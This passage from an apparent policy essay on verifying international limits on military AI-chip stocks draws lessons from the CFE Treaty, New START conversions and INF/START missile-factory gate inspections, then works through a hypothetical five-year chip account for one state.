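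Washington had this leverage because the Soviet Union had to declare its weapons before anyone ratified the treaty. Chip negotiators should also ask for the first declaration before ratification. If a government learned only afterward that its rival had left out a whole agency's data centres, it would have to tolerate the omission or abandon an agreement already in force.

### A settlement that counted the tanks anyway

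In May 1991 President Gorbachev sent General Moiseyev to Washington with a compromise that let each side keep its reading of Article III. The Soviet Union made it legally binding at a special conference in Vienna on 14 June, and the other signatories accepted it.

The Soviet Union could leave the disputed tanks with its coastal and naval units, but it could not raise their number above the November 1990 level, and the rest of its forces had to make room for them under the ceiling:

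tanks allowed elsewhere = 13,150 − 933 = 12,217

If the naval units gave up 100 tanks, the army could have 100 more. The Soviet Union had to make extra cuts equal to the disputed coastal and naval holdings. It would destroy or convert half of the 933 tanks inside the treaty area, withdraw the rest, and destroy or convert as many tanks beyond the Urals as it withdrew. Half of 933 is 466.5, so the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up to 467.

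The terms were easier for armoured vehicles. The Soviet Union could keep 753 of them by removing the seats along one side and welding in ammunition racks, which made them a type the treaty did not count. The Strategic Rocket Forces' 1,701 vehicles also stayed outside the count, on the grounds that they served internal security. These vehicles had to be armoured personnel carriers, and their number could not grow.

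To prevent another such dispute, the Soviet statement added that all land-based equipment in the treaty's categories would count "irrespective of assignment" unless a text specifically exempted it. The American analysis calls this provision in many ways the most important.

A chip agreement would need the same provision, because moving a data centre from one agency to another takes only paperwork. If a ceiling applied to chips belonging to "the armed forces", the defence ministry could reduce the declared military total by signing 20,000 GPUs over to an intelligence service, without moving them from their guarded building. Some chips would fall outside such a ceiling without any transfer. Los Alamos belongs to the US Department of Energy, so a limit on the Pentagon's chips would not cover any of the laboratory's supercomputers.

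The agreement would close both gaps if it counted every chip inside a closed site, whichever agency owns it, and listed the sites and the chips' serial numbers. Every other chip in the country would be open to inspection, so there would be no third category of chips that are neither military nor inspected.

If two governments still disagreed about a group of chips, they could copy the Soviet settlement. With a ceiling of 300,000 and 20,000 disputed chips at an intelligence agency, the state could hold 280,000 at its other closed sites without conceding anything about the 20,000. It would be hard to prove that the disputed group had not grown. In the Soviet case, the other parties could request challenge inspections, short-notice visits that the host may refuse. Soviet negotiators accepted that systematic refusal would amount to rejecting the obligation. Hosts would normally refuse such visits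 to closed chip sites, so inspectors would have to rely on records of what had gone in.

### Weapons moved before the count

The Soviet Union had also moved many more weapons out of the treaty area before it signed. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) says that between January 1989 and November 1990 it withdrew 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals. That makes 57,300 weapons, nearly as many as the 63,870 that remained in the treaty area.

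Moving equipment east of the Urals before the treaty was signed broke no rule. In March 1991 a British minister called the stockpile "not illegal under the treaty" but a cause for concern (Hansard, 1991). The treaty based each country's cuts on its holdings at signature or when the treaty took effect, whichever were larger. A tank that crossed the Urals the day before the signing was counted in neither figure, so nobody had to destroy it.

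American officials had predicted that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy about 100,000 weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) puts the required cuts at about 23,000. The committee thought that the Soviet military moved equipment partly to avoid destroying it, but also because Moscow had announced cuts of its own and agreed to withdraw from Eastern Europe. Koulik and Kokoski report that the United States also avoided destroying some weapons by giving about 14% of its tanks in Europe to Egypt and several other countries.

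In June 1991 Moscow promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals, about a quarter of those it had moved there. It also promised not to store the rest in sets ready for new army units. These political promises were not legally binding, but they had some value because satellites could count tanks in open storage, and tanks that had rusted in Siberia would reportedly need at least two years of work to return to peak condition. Satellites cannot see GPUs in a warehouse, and a state could use them again as soon as it had racks and power for them.

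The Senate committee thought the only practical alternative would have been to negotiate faster. Koulik and Kokoski suggest that the parties could have negotiated a separate ban on such movements. Either approach would help with chips, but a state could still act between the first rumour of talks and the first rule. An earlier cut-off date would remove much of the incentive to move chips in that period. The opening account would start from a date before governments announced the agreement, and each state would have to explain what had happened to its chips since then.

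Suppose a commercial data hall had 50,000 chips on the cut-off date and inspectors found 38,000 a year later. The state would have to show where the other 12,000 went. If it had sold them abroad, it could produce the export papers and the buyer's confirmation. Any chips it could not explain would count toward its excluded total. An account that started on the day inspectors arrived would omit all 12,000.

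Governments may object that this applies a new rule to past conduct. The rule would not make the earlier movements illegal, but would only require a state to account for them, which honest owners should be able to do from their invoices. A more serious problem is that a state might foresee the talks and move its chips before the cut-off date. An earlier date would reduce that risk, but older records are less reliable.

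Intelligence estimates could not replace those records. American officials at first thought that the Soviet declaration was short by 20,000 to 40,000 weapons. By January 1991 US intelligence had cut its estimate of the shortfall to 2,000 to 3,000. Analysts who misjudged the number of tanks and heavy guns by that much would probably do worse with chips, which are small enough to fit in ordinary boxes.

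The CFE Treaty also counted only weapons within a set geographical area. *Inspections and Verification* reports that if a country built up its forces outside the treaty's scope enough to threaten the balance in Europe, the others could withdraw on 150 days' notice. This drastic remedy would end the inspections just when they mattered most. A chip agreement should cover a state's chips wherever they are, including any that its army keeps at bases abroad.

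### How launchers left the count under New START

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from February 2011 to February 2026. Each side could have up to 1,550 warheads on deployed weapons, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. A launcher here means a silo, a mobile launcher or a submarine tube that fires one missile.

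A country could reduce its total by converting launchers instead of scrapping them. *New START ABA*, the US government's analysis of the text, explains that a launcher or bomber stopped counting once its owner had made it incapable of using long-range missiles or nuclear weapons. The other side had to be able to confirm the results of the conversion, and the owner had to show it the first converted item of each type.

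The owner could also devise a new procedure, but it had to notify the other side and, if asked, discuss and demonstrate the procedure through the treaty's joint commission. It could use the procedure before the other side was satisfied. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes the rules as "far less demanding" than those of START, the earlier treaty, and says they gave both countries more flexibility in how they made their cuts.

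The US Navy converted four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 in all. It reportedly removed the gas generators that push the missile out and bolted the covers shut. The Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Kristensen (2017) reported in *New START Data* that the American total had fallen to exactly 800, the treaty limit. Counting the 97 converted tubes and bombers would have raised it to 897, about 12% over the limit.

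### Russia's complaint

On 27 February 2018 Russia's Foreign Ministry complained that the United States had reached the limit partly by unilaterally excluding these 97 items. It said Russia could not confirm that the conversions had made them incapable of nuclear use, according to the state news agency TASS. The ministry repeated the complaint that October (TASS, 2018). Russia also objected that the United States did not count four silos it had labelled "training silos". The United States said they were replicas that could not launch a missile.

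The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. While the treaty lasted, Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes stayed disabled. The treaty's protocol also let the owner choose among several procedures. For example, the owner could make the tube too short or too narrow for any missile, which would have been hard to reverse, or could remove the launch equipment.

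Washington had the stronger case on the choice of procedure, but Russia had a fair point about confirmation. The treaty required that the other side be able to confirm the result, but never said who would decide whether it could. It required a demonstration without requiring that the other side find it convincing.

The two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement but never issued it. There is no sign that they later settled the dispute. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, including those on conversions, according to the US State Department (2025). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), published that day, the Russian Foreign Ministry still accused Washington of a "material breach", though it did not mention the tubes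 or bombers.

The American reply had depended on inspections, which Russia no longer has the right to make. No treaty would stop the US Navy from reopening the 56 tubes or require it to tell Russia.

### Chips that a state says it has converted

A state near its ceiling could similarly disable the fast links between 5,000 GPUs, announce that they could no longer train large models, and subtract them from its excluded total. If the change were only a software setting, a technician could reverse it in minutes. Even a physical change, such as cutting the links, would leave each GPU able to run smaller models on its own.

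The safest rule is to lower the excluded total only for witnessed destruction or a return to an inspected hall, and never for an alteration to the chip. A chip would count until the inspectorate, not the owner, decided that the proof was good enough. This reverses the New START procedure, under which the owner could go ahead while the other side was still asking questions.

If the parties allow some conversions, they should list the altered chips separately in the account. The US State Department did this for the bombers, listing 41 B-52Hs as "equipped for non-nuclear armaments", but it left the converted tubes out of its launcher total, which fell to 280, or 20 for each submarine. A separate line at least lets others see how many items might return to the count. A cap on conversions, like the CFE Treaty's limit of 750 converted tanks, would also restrict how much a state could gain by reversing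 them all.

Returned chips carry a similar risk when an agreement ends. As soon as inspections stopped, a state could move every returned chip back to its bases, and nobody would have the right to ask where the chips had gone. Destroyed chips could not be brought back, so an agreement with a fixed end date should require states to make at least part of any reduction by destroying chips, especially their newest ones, which would still be useful when the agreement expired.

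## Gate inspections at missile factories and at closed computing sites

Inspectors who may not enter a site can still check what passes through a controlled gate, or portal, and patrol the fence around the site. This method is called portal monitoring. In July 1988, American inspectors took up residence outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and Soviet inspectors did the same outside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, but neither team could go inside. Their work is the nearest precedent for counting chips at the gate of a closed military site, though they had an easier job because they were looking for something large enough to fill a railcar.

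### Two missiles that looked alike

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned types, the SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. Joseph Harahan, who wrote the official American history of the inspections, reports in *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* that the two missiles had similar first stages, travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. But the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. An SS-20 in an SS-25 canister would have looked like a lawful shipment, so the inspectors needed a way to detect this 20 cm difference inside a closed canister.

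The United States assembled no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, but it opened its Magna plant to inspectors for reciprocity. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years.

### The procedure at the gate

The inspection protocol of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* required the host to keep an agreed perimeter with one main gate, which at most one road and one railway line could pass through. The site could have two other exits, which the inspectors fitted with sensors. Any vehicle able to hold a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave by the main gate, and no aircraft could land inside the perimeter except in an emergency.

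American inspectors began patrolling the 4.7 km fence at the Votkinsk missile factory on their first day, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They worked in pairs, watched the gate around the clock and compiled their measurements in a monthly report, with an original for each government.

At the gate, they sorted outgoing cargo in four steps:

1. The host declared any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage, and stated whether it contained a missile or stage of that size.
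2. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light, it left without further inspection.
3. If the vehicle was big enough but the host said it held no such missile, the inspectors could look inside. The host then had to prove that any large container or covered object was harmless.
4. If the host declared a permitted missile, the inspectors measured the canister from outside and could X-ray its contents. Eight times a year they could also have the canister's front end opened and measure the stages, but the missile stayed inside.

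The size threshold kept the work manageable. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, but Soviet inspectors only had to measure cargo that might exceed 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of a Pershing II missile's first stage. At first they used a measuring tape and a fixed rod.

The eight openings were a deterrent but could not have found every banned missile. If a plant shipped 80 missiles a year and ten were banned, eight random openings would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. If only one was banned, the chance would be one in ten. X-raying every missile would catch the ones that random openings miss.

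### Nine days in March 1990

The American X-ray machine, CargoScan, was not ready when the inspections began. American technicians finished installing it in January 1990 and declared that it worked. Soviet officials disagreed, raising concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes.

On 1 March the plant declared a railcar carrying a missile. The Americans measured it and asked for a scan, but the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to leave the railcar in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments talked. On 9 March plant officials announced that they were taking it away. The American commander protested, had photographs taken and used the right to have the canister opened. Two more missile railcars left that day without a scan, although inspectors examined them by hand.

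Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days they agreed on changes to the procedure, and CargoScan was in use by the end of the month. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

By then the Americans had monitored the gate for 20 months without the machine they considered essential. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that some officials had already concluded that the United States was prone to technological "overkill" and that complex instruments caused delays. But they thought the same equipment might be needed for the next treaty.

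A chip agreement could avoid this kind of dispute by settling in advance whether cargo waits outside or inspectors open it when a gate instrument is missing or broken. The INF protocol let inspectors open canisters, but only eight times a year, so the Americans could not have relied on this for every missile.

### Numbered missiles under START

At Votkinsk, the INF inspectors were looking for a type of missile that the treaty banned. START, which the two countries signed in 1991, limited missiles that each side could keep, so its inspectors also had to count them. The United States could monitor Votkinsk and a second plant at Pavlograd, and the Soviet Union could monitor one at Promontory, Utah, according to the Heritage Foundation's *New START*.

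The START rules in the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* required the host to declare large cargo at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate and to give the number and type of any missiles. Each container could hold only one missile. If the host said that a vehicle held no missile, it could choose how to prove this, for example by letting inspectors weigh the vehicle or look inside. When a railcar went out through the gate only to turn around, two monitors had to stay with it until it was back inside.

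START also gave each mobile intercontinental missile a unique identifier, a production number that never repeated. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* explains that the host applied the numbers using its own technology. Existing missiles had a number on the canister. New ones also had a number on the first stage, and the host had to declare which two numbers belonged together. Inspectors read the number at the factory gate and again on later visits to bases. When a missile moved, the host reported its number, its new location and the date of the change, according to the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*.

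New START ended continuous monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory but kept the missiles' identification numbers, which inspectors still checked at missile bases, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. A chip agreement could not rely on a similar second check, because inspectors would never visit the military sites holding the chips.

A number that the host applies is also as easy to copy as the serial number on a server. The host would struggle to keep two missiles with the same number apart through years of inspections, but it could move two GPUs with the same number into different closed buildings on the same day.

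### Tags and seals

A tag identifies an item and a seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, but neither prevents access. Inspectors at START sites each carried a roll of tamper-indicating tape, according to the US State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*. More elaborate seals include a loop of optical fibre that carries a beam of light. If someone cuts the loop, the seal records the interruption.

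The main argument for tags is that they turn a limit on weapons into a ban on untagged ones. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, propose issuing exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons. A single untagged weapon is then evidence of a violation, and inspectors don't have to count the rest. In *Tags* (1990), they considered the method for more than 140,000 tanks, guns and other items in 21 countries, which would have been very expensive to monitor with human inspectors alone.

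Tags work only if nobody can copy a tag, fool the device that reads it or move it to another weapon. Fetter and Garwin suggest mixing glitter into a layer of epoxy on the weapon. The flakes settle in a random three-dimensional pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare later, but that a forger cannot reproduce. Part of a glued tag could be made to melt or change colour on contact with the solvent that loosens the glue, to stop anyone from moving it. A layer that reacted to heat would have exposed the use of the hair dryer in the Supermicro case.

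The tag also has to be on the right part. A tag on a tank's fender is useless because a crew can unbolt the fender and attach it to one tank after another as each is moved, so Fetter and Garwin would tag the turret. An AI server's case can be reused in the same way, so the tag belongs on the GPU package or on the board to which it is permanently attached.

An inspector has to examine most tags of this kind up close, so they would be of little use once a chip was inside a closed site. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits the idea of a tag kept separate from its warhead, for hosts who object to attaching foreign devices. During a short-notice inspection, the host has to show that each warhead has its tag. Separate tags would address an army's concern about foreign electronics in a secure room, but inspectors would still have to see the racks.

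*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips inside an enclosure that shows tampering. It argues that this is enough for verification because nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. The proposal faces a similar limit at a closed site, where inspectors would see the enclosures only if the chips came out again.

### A gate for chips

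Some AI proposals borrow from the missile treaties. Scher and Thiergart cite START as a precedent for the guarded exits they want at AI data centres. They think inspectors could be given shared control of the existing fences and cameras in under two years, with strong political support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, describes portal monitoring at chip factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats the IAEA's seals as the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspections.

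None of these proposals places an inspection gate at a closed military site. The following design for such a gate is inferred from the missile cases and is untested.

In the earlier example, a state moves ten Rubin racks from a commercial hall to a closed site. After the electronic identity check at the hall, inspectors watch the crew pack each rack into a crate. The inspectors seal and weigh the crate, photograph the seal and record which GPUs are inside.

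At the closed site, the truck stops at an inspection building outside the fence. Inspectors count ten crates, compare each seal with its photograph and weigh the crates again. If everything matches, they record the arrival, remove the seals and send a few of the seals to a laboratory, where technicians check them for forgery. The army then takes the racks inside, and inspectors don't learn where in the building they go.

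Chips leaving the closed site pass through the same building, where inspectors match them to the registry and seal them for the journey to an inspected hall. Fetter and Garwin saw the same need to check missiles that returned to the factory for maintenance, because without tags a state could send back fakes and receive real missiles in exchange.

The workload for declared chips would be modest. A month's delivery of 20,000 Rubin GPUs would fill about 278 racks. At ten minutes per crated rack, one team could check the seals in about 46 hours.

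The site would also need a rule for everything else that enters. In May 1988, the Soviet Union promised to ship nothing from its monitored plant that was at least as big as an SS-20 without its front section but smaller than an SS-20 canister. This spared inspectors from judging items of the sizes that would have been hardest to assess. A state could likewise promise to bring AI accelerators into its closed sites only in sealed crates. A single loose GPU at the gate would then be a violation, however many GPUs the site lawfully held.

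### What an X-ray would show

CargoScan had to measure one large object whose dimensions both governments knew. Checking a server crate by X-ray would be harder. The image could probably show that a crate was empty or held bricks, and perhaps that a server had the right number of large chip packages on its boards, though thick metal cooling plates might hide some of them.

Imaging could not show that a chip worked or distinguish between two GPUs of the same model. A dummy with broken or rejected chips in the right places might pass. Imaging would therefore be a poor substitute for the identity check at the commercial hall.

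At the closed site, imaging would be more useful for cargo that the army says contains no accelerators. But the army also brings in radios, radar parts and encryption equipment, and it would not want foreigners to keep pictures of them. One compromise is a machine that compares the image with stored patterns and displays only "clear" or "open". Both sides would have to trust its software, and a false alarm would lead to an argument about opening a secret device. Judging by the CargoScan dispute, they might take a long time to agree on such a machine.

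### Small cargo, many doors

Gate inspections worked at missile factories because a missile stage was too large to leave in a car. An H100 plug-in card is about 27 cm long, and an employee could carry several in a backpack. If 20 employees each took two cards a day through a staff entrance, they would bring in 10,000 in 250 working days. Ordinary base security would not prevent this, because the site's owner would be organising the smuggling.

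The newest hardware is less portable, because Rubin GPUs come on boards built for heavy, liquid-cooled racks. But a crew could take a rack apart and bring in its 72 GPUs by van, among office computers and network switches.

A size threshold low enough to cover the van would also cover every other van. Inspectors at Magna could ignore most vehicles because they were too small, but inspectors at a closed computing site would have to search or scan nearly every vehicle and bag. Fetter and Garwin similarly thought that detectors at loading points might work for nuclear cruise missiles on submarines, which have few openings, but not on surface ships, where there are too many ways to bring a missile on board.

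Gate inspections are also weaker at sites with many entrances. The INF protocol could limit a factory to one main gate and two other exits, but a large military base may have a dozen roads, a runway and a dock. An air base could not operate under a ban on landing aircraft. Inspectors could instead fence off just the data hall. A hall of 200 by 100 metres would need 600 metres of fence, an eighth of the length of the Votkinsk fence. Fetter and Garwin estimated in 1989 that a fence with sensors would cost $1 million per kilometre, which makes this one about $600,000 before inflation. But this would bring foreign inspectors much closer to the secret work, and the army could fill an ordinary-looking building next door with undeclared chips.

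Inspecting the gate would also reveal where the site is. The missile factories at Votkinsk and Magna were well known, but an intelligence agency may not admit that a data centre exists. Even at an acknowledged site, resident inspectors would see when staff worked late and which contractors visited. Fetter and Garwin expected governments to resist gates around their most sensitive military areas for this reason.

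Inspectors cannot monitor the gate of a site they don't know about. Fetter and Garwin argue that tags would still make a hidden stock of missiles costly, because the cheater would need separate covert facilities to maintain them, test them and train crews. That is less of an obstacle for chips. A hidden data centre needs power, cooling and technicians, but the technicians can train at an ordinary commercial data centre that uses the same GPU models.

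### The sender's gate or the site's gate

Every missile assembled at Votkinsk had to pass through the factory gate once, whereas a closed data centre is only one of many places where a chip might end up. The closest equivalent for chips is therefore the gate they leave through, at the packaging plant, the server factory or the inspected hall. Inspectors can open every box there, and the host has far fewer military secrets to protect than at a closed data centre.

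The two gates would reveal different kinds of cheating.

| Event | Would inspectors at the sender's gate notice? | Would inspectors at the closed site's gate notice? |
|---|---|---|
| An inspected hall ships chips without declaring them | Yes, if they watch every exit | Only if the chips come to that site |
| Someone swaps chips on the road | No | Yes, if the seals work |
| Declared chips go to a secret site instead | No | Yes, because they never arrive |
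| Chips arrive from a hidden stock | No | Yes, if they search the cargo |
| Chips leave the closed site for a secret one | No | Yes, if they search the cargo |

Most of what the sender's gate misses would not affect the excluded total, because the registry counts chips as excluded as soon as they leave the hall. The exception is the hidden stock, which was never in the total. Only a gate at the closed site might catch those chips, and only if the inspectors search ordinary deliveries as well as sealed crates.

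An operator at the sending site could evade a request to see a particular chip by saying that it had just been shipped out. Mauricio Baker suggests requiring data centres and warehouses to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that inspectors have time to ask to see them.

Inspecting at the sender's gate would also take fewer staff. A resident team of 30 at each of ten closed sites would require 300 people, most of whom would spend their shifts checking ordinary goods such as groceries and office furniture. At commercial halls, cameras and shared guards could watch for undeclared removals, and a travelling team could attend each declared transfer.

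An agreement should therefore require checks at the sender's gate for every transfer, and make a gate at the closed site optional for a few large, acknowledged data centres. Such a site has enough power and cooling to run a hidden stock of chips without attracting attention, because satellite images would show only a known military data centre. With a good gate there, a state would have to run those chips somewhere else and hide that building as well. In return for accepting the gate, the state could ask the verifier to assume a smaller undeclared inflow, which would give the state more room under the ceiling.

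## What the cases share, with a worked account for one state

The missile gates are the last of eight cases, three about AI chips and five about nuclear material, tanks and missiles. None closely resembles a closed military stock of chips, but several went wrong at similar points.

| Case | What was counted | Who could enter | How items left the count | What was known of the opening stock | What went wrong or was never tested |
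|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI agreements | AI chips, from the factory onward | Inspectors, with less access at sensitive sites | Certified destruction | Declarations and a few years of sales records | No state has adopted one, and none has a rule for moving chips into closed sites |
| US export control | Exported AI chips | Auditors, where the owner lets them in | No settled rule | No record of chips inside the United States | Location checks are untested against a government that wants to deceive them |
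| Smuggled AI servers | Servers sold to firms in Southeast Asia | Sellers' staff and US officials | Secret shipments, according to prosecutors | Sales records, in one case 50,000 GPUs short | Dummies allegedly stood in for missing servers |
| IAEA safeguards | Civilian uranium and plutonium | IAEA inspectors | The agency agreed that the material was used up or unrecoverable | A declaration that inspectors could check on site | Some countries had undeclared material |
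| Submarine fuel | Uranium before and after naval use | No inspectors during naval use | An arrangement with the IAEA | Zero naval fuel in Australia | No country has completed an arrangement |
| British withdrawals | Civil nuclear material at listed sites | IAEA inspectors, at civil sites only | Advance notice from Britain | Britain's own figure, which its records could not fully explain | Notices did not cover plutonium that was never under inspection |
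| Tanks and missile launchers | Weapons of listed types | Inspectors from the other parties | Destruction or conversion | A Soviet declaration that left out almost 5,500 weapons | Owners reassigned or converted weapons and stopped counting them |
| Missile factory gates | Large missiles leaving a plant | Inspectors stayed outside | START kept each missile's number on record after it left | Not needed to check new missiles | Nobody has tried a gate with cargo as small as chips |

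### Why the errors lasted

In most of these cases the counting worked. The larger errors came from items that were missing from the list or that the owner had removed from it. A chip account is therefore likely to be most reliable for declared transfers and least reliable for the opening stock and undeclared inflow.

Nuclear inspectors can correct old mistakes at the next count. Inspectors never count the accelerators at a closed military site, so the error in its opening inventory stays in the account, and any undeclared inflow adds to that error.

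It also mattered who decided that an item no longer counted. The IAEA decides this for nuclear waste, so any argument happens while the material is still counted. The owners of the disputed tanks and launch tubes made the decision themselves, and the other side could only object afterwards.

No case combined a stock closed to inspectors, a steady lawful inflow and a ceiling. Britain had a closed stock and withdrawals from inspection into it, but no ceiling. The tank treaty had ceilings, but inspectors could visit the tanks. An account of excluded chips would need all three, so an invented example is the best way to see how it might behave.

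### Five years of one state's account

Suppose a state declares an opening stock of 200,000 H100-equivalents. Outside analysts estimate the stock at 150,000 to 300,000, a factor-of-two range about as wide as most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales.

A real range could easily be wider. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares its model of Nvidia's sales with Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. The model's estimate was 2.54 million, about 15% too low, even though quarterly accounts and many price reports were available for it. Analysts estimating a military stock would have much less data.

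Each year the state declares transfers of 50,000 H100-equivalents into its closed sites. Over five years it also returns 20,000 to inspected halls and destroys 30,000 in front of witnesses:

200,000 + (5 × 50,000) − 20,000 − 30,000 = 400,000

The book inventory is therefore 400,000. If the opening stock was really 300,000, the same movements give 500,000. Inspectors also think that up to 10,000 a year could have entered without a declaration, which raises the upper bound to 550,000. The book inventory is 50,000 below the ceiling of 450,000, but inspectors can't verify that the state complies because the true stock could be 100,000 above it.

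The next table assumes that the returns and destruction are spread evenly over the five years. The low estimate starts from 150,000 and assumes no undeclared inflow.

| End of year | Low estimate | Book inventory | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 190,000 | 240,000 | 350,000 |
| 2 | 230,000 | 280,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 320,000 | 450,000 |
| 4 | 310,000 | 360,000 | 500,000 |
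| 5 | 350,000 | 400,000 | 550,000 |

For three years inspectors can confirm that the state is within the ceiling. In the fourth year they no longer can, even though the state has not changed its behavior. The parties should expect this and agree in advance on what to do when the upper bound crosses the ceiling. Otherwise one government will call it a violation and the other will cite its own records in its defense.

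The figure of 10,000 a year would have to be based on the limits of inspection, such as gaps in factory records and the number of chips that random tests in commercial halls might miss. By Epoch AI's rating, that equals about 16 Rubin racks, which satellites would probably miss. The image classifier behind Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

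It may seem harsh to assume that the opening stock and the undeclared inflow are both at their highest. Epoch AI reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of its estimates, and if the two limits here were 95th percentiles of independent errors, a statistician would combine them roughly like this:

√(100,000² + 50,000²) ≈ 112,000

The upper bound would then be about 512,000 instead of 550,000, which is still over the ceiling. But the errors are probably not independent. A government that hid chips on the first day is more likely than others to secretly bring in more later, so adding the two errors in full is safer.

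### What would narrow the gap

The upper bound is 150,000 above the book inventory. The opening stock accounts for 100,000 of that gap and undeclared inflow for the other 50,000. To verify compliance, inspectors have to lower the upper bound by 100,000, which means showing that:

highest opening stock + undeclared inflow ≤ 250,000

Ruling out all undeclared inflow would not be enough, because the upper bound would still be 500,000. Proving that the opening stock was no more than 200,000 would be just enough. Inspectors should therefore work on the opening stock first.

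*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a "census" of chips made before tracking begins, based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. It predicts that a registry would be cheap enough to include fairly small holdings, and that unaccounted-for computing power could fall to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. That seems optimistic for a military that bought some of its chips through front companies, but even an incomplete census could help. If sales records showed that the military had received at most 230,000 H100-equivalents before the account began, the upper bound would fall to 480,000. Inspectors could then close the rest of the gap by cutting the possible undeclared inflow from 10,000 a year to 4,000.

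Undeclared inflow may be highest at the start. In Scher and colleagues' draft schedule, governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the remaining clusters above the treaty's threshold would take up to two years. Until then, a state could move chips from unregistered small clusters to a base without causing a shortfall in any inspected hall. A constant 10,000 a year is therefore probably too low for the first two years and too high for later ones.

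The state could also close the gap without letting anyone into its bases, by bringing out another 100,000 H100-equivalents for witnessed destruction. This would lower the upper bound to 450,000, whatever the opening stock had been. The state may lose little by doing this. Epoch AI thinks that AI chips typically last three to six years, so many of the opening chips would be broken or nearly worn out by the end of the account.

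If nobody had witnessed the destruction of the original 30,000, the upper bound would be 580,000. A state that destroyed its old chips without witnesses would lose as much room under the ceiling as it would from three years of suspected undeclared inflow.

How much a gap of 150,000 matters depends on what the agreement is for. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban AI training runs above a fixed size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If chips train at half their peak 8-bit speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, 150,000 H100s would reach the lowest of these limits in about two hours and the highest in 78 days. The 400,000 recorded H100-equivalents would take less than half as long. A ceiling of this size therefore can't prevent a banned training run at a closed site, but it can limit how much computing power one military builds up relative to another.

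### More computing power from the same number of chips

An account that recorded only the number of chips would not show changes in their computing power. Suppose the state returns 100,000 chips rated at one H100-equivalent each and takes in 100,000 rated at four. The number of chips stays the same, but computing power rises by 300,000 H100-equivalents. Added to the movements already in the account, this exchange would raise the book inventory from 400,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents.

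According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of each chip in leading systems has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so a fourfold improvement takes about three years. An army that replaced its chips only when they wore out could therefore increase its computing power several-fold without adding chips.

The size of the increase also depends on how the parties rate the chips. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about four times the H100's 989 trillion. The Rubin also has 3.6 times as much memory as the H100.

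| Basis for the rating | H100-equivalents per Rubin GPU | Increase from swapping 100,000 H100s for Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3.6 | 260,000 |
| 16-bit speed | 4.0 | 304,000 |
| 8-bit speed | 8.8 | 784,000 |

Scher and colleagues' draft does not settle which rating to use. It defines an H100-equivalent either by 16-bit speed or by a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each input. An H100's score is nearly the same at 8 and 16 bits, so an inspector can use either. A Rubin GPU's 8-bit score is more than twice its 16-bit score. A state near its ceiling would argue for the lower rating when the chips went in and the higher one when they came out. The account should therefore subtract each chip at the rating used to add it.

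Specification sheets can introduce another factor of two if they include the speedup from skipping zeros. University of Tübingen's *H100* includes it in the 16-bit speed it lists, 1,979 trillion operations per second. Anyone who compared that figure with Rubin's speed without the speedup would count a Rubin GPU as two H100s instead of four.

Navies faced a similar problem, because replacing an old battleship with a larger one does not change the number of ships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited tonnage as well. Scher and colleagues note that the parties listed their capital ships and the tonnage of each, and promised to notify one another when they replaced one.

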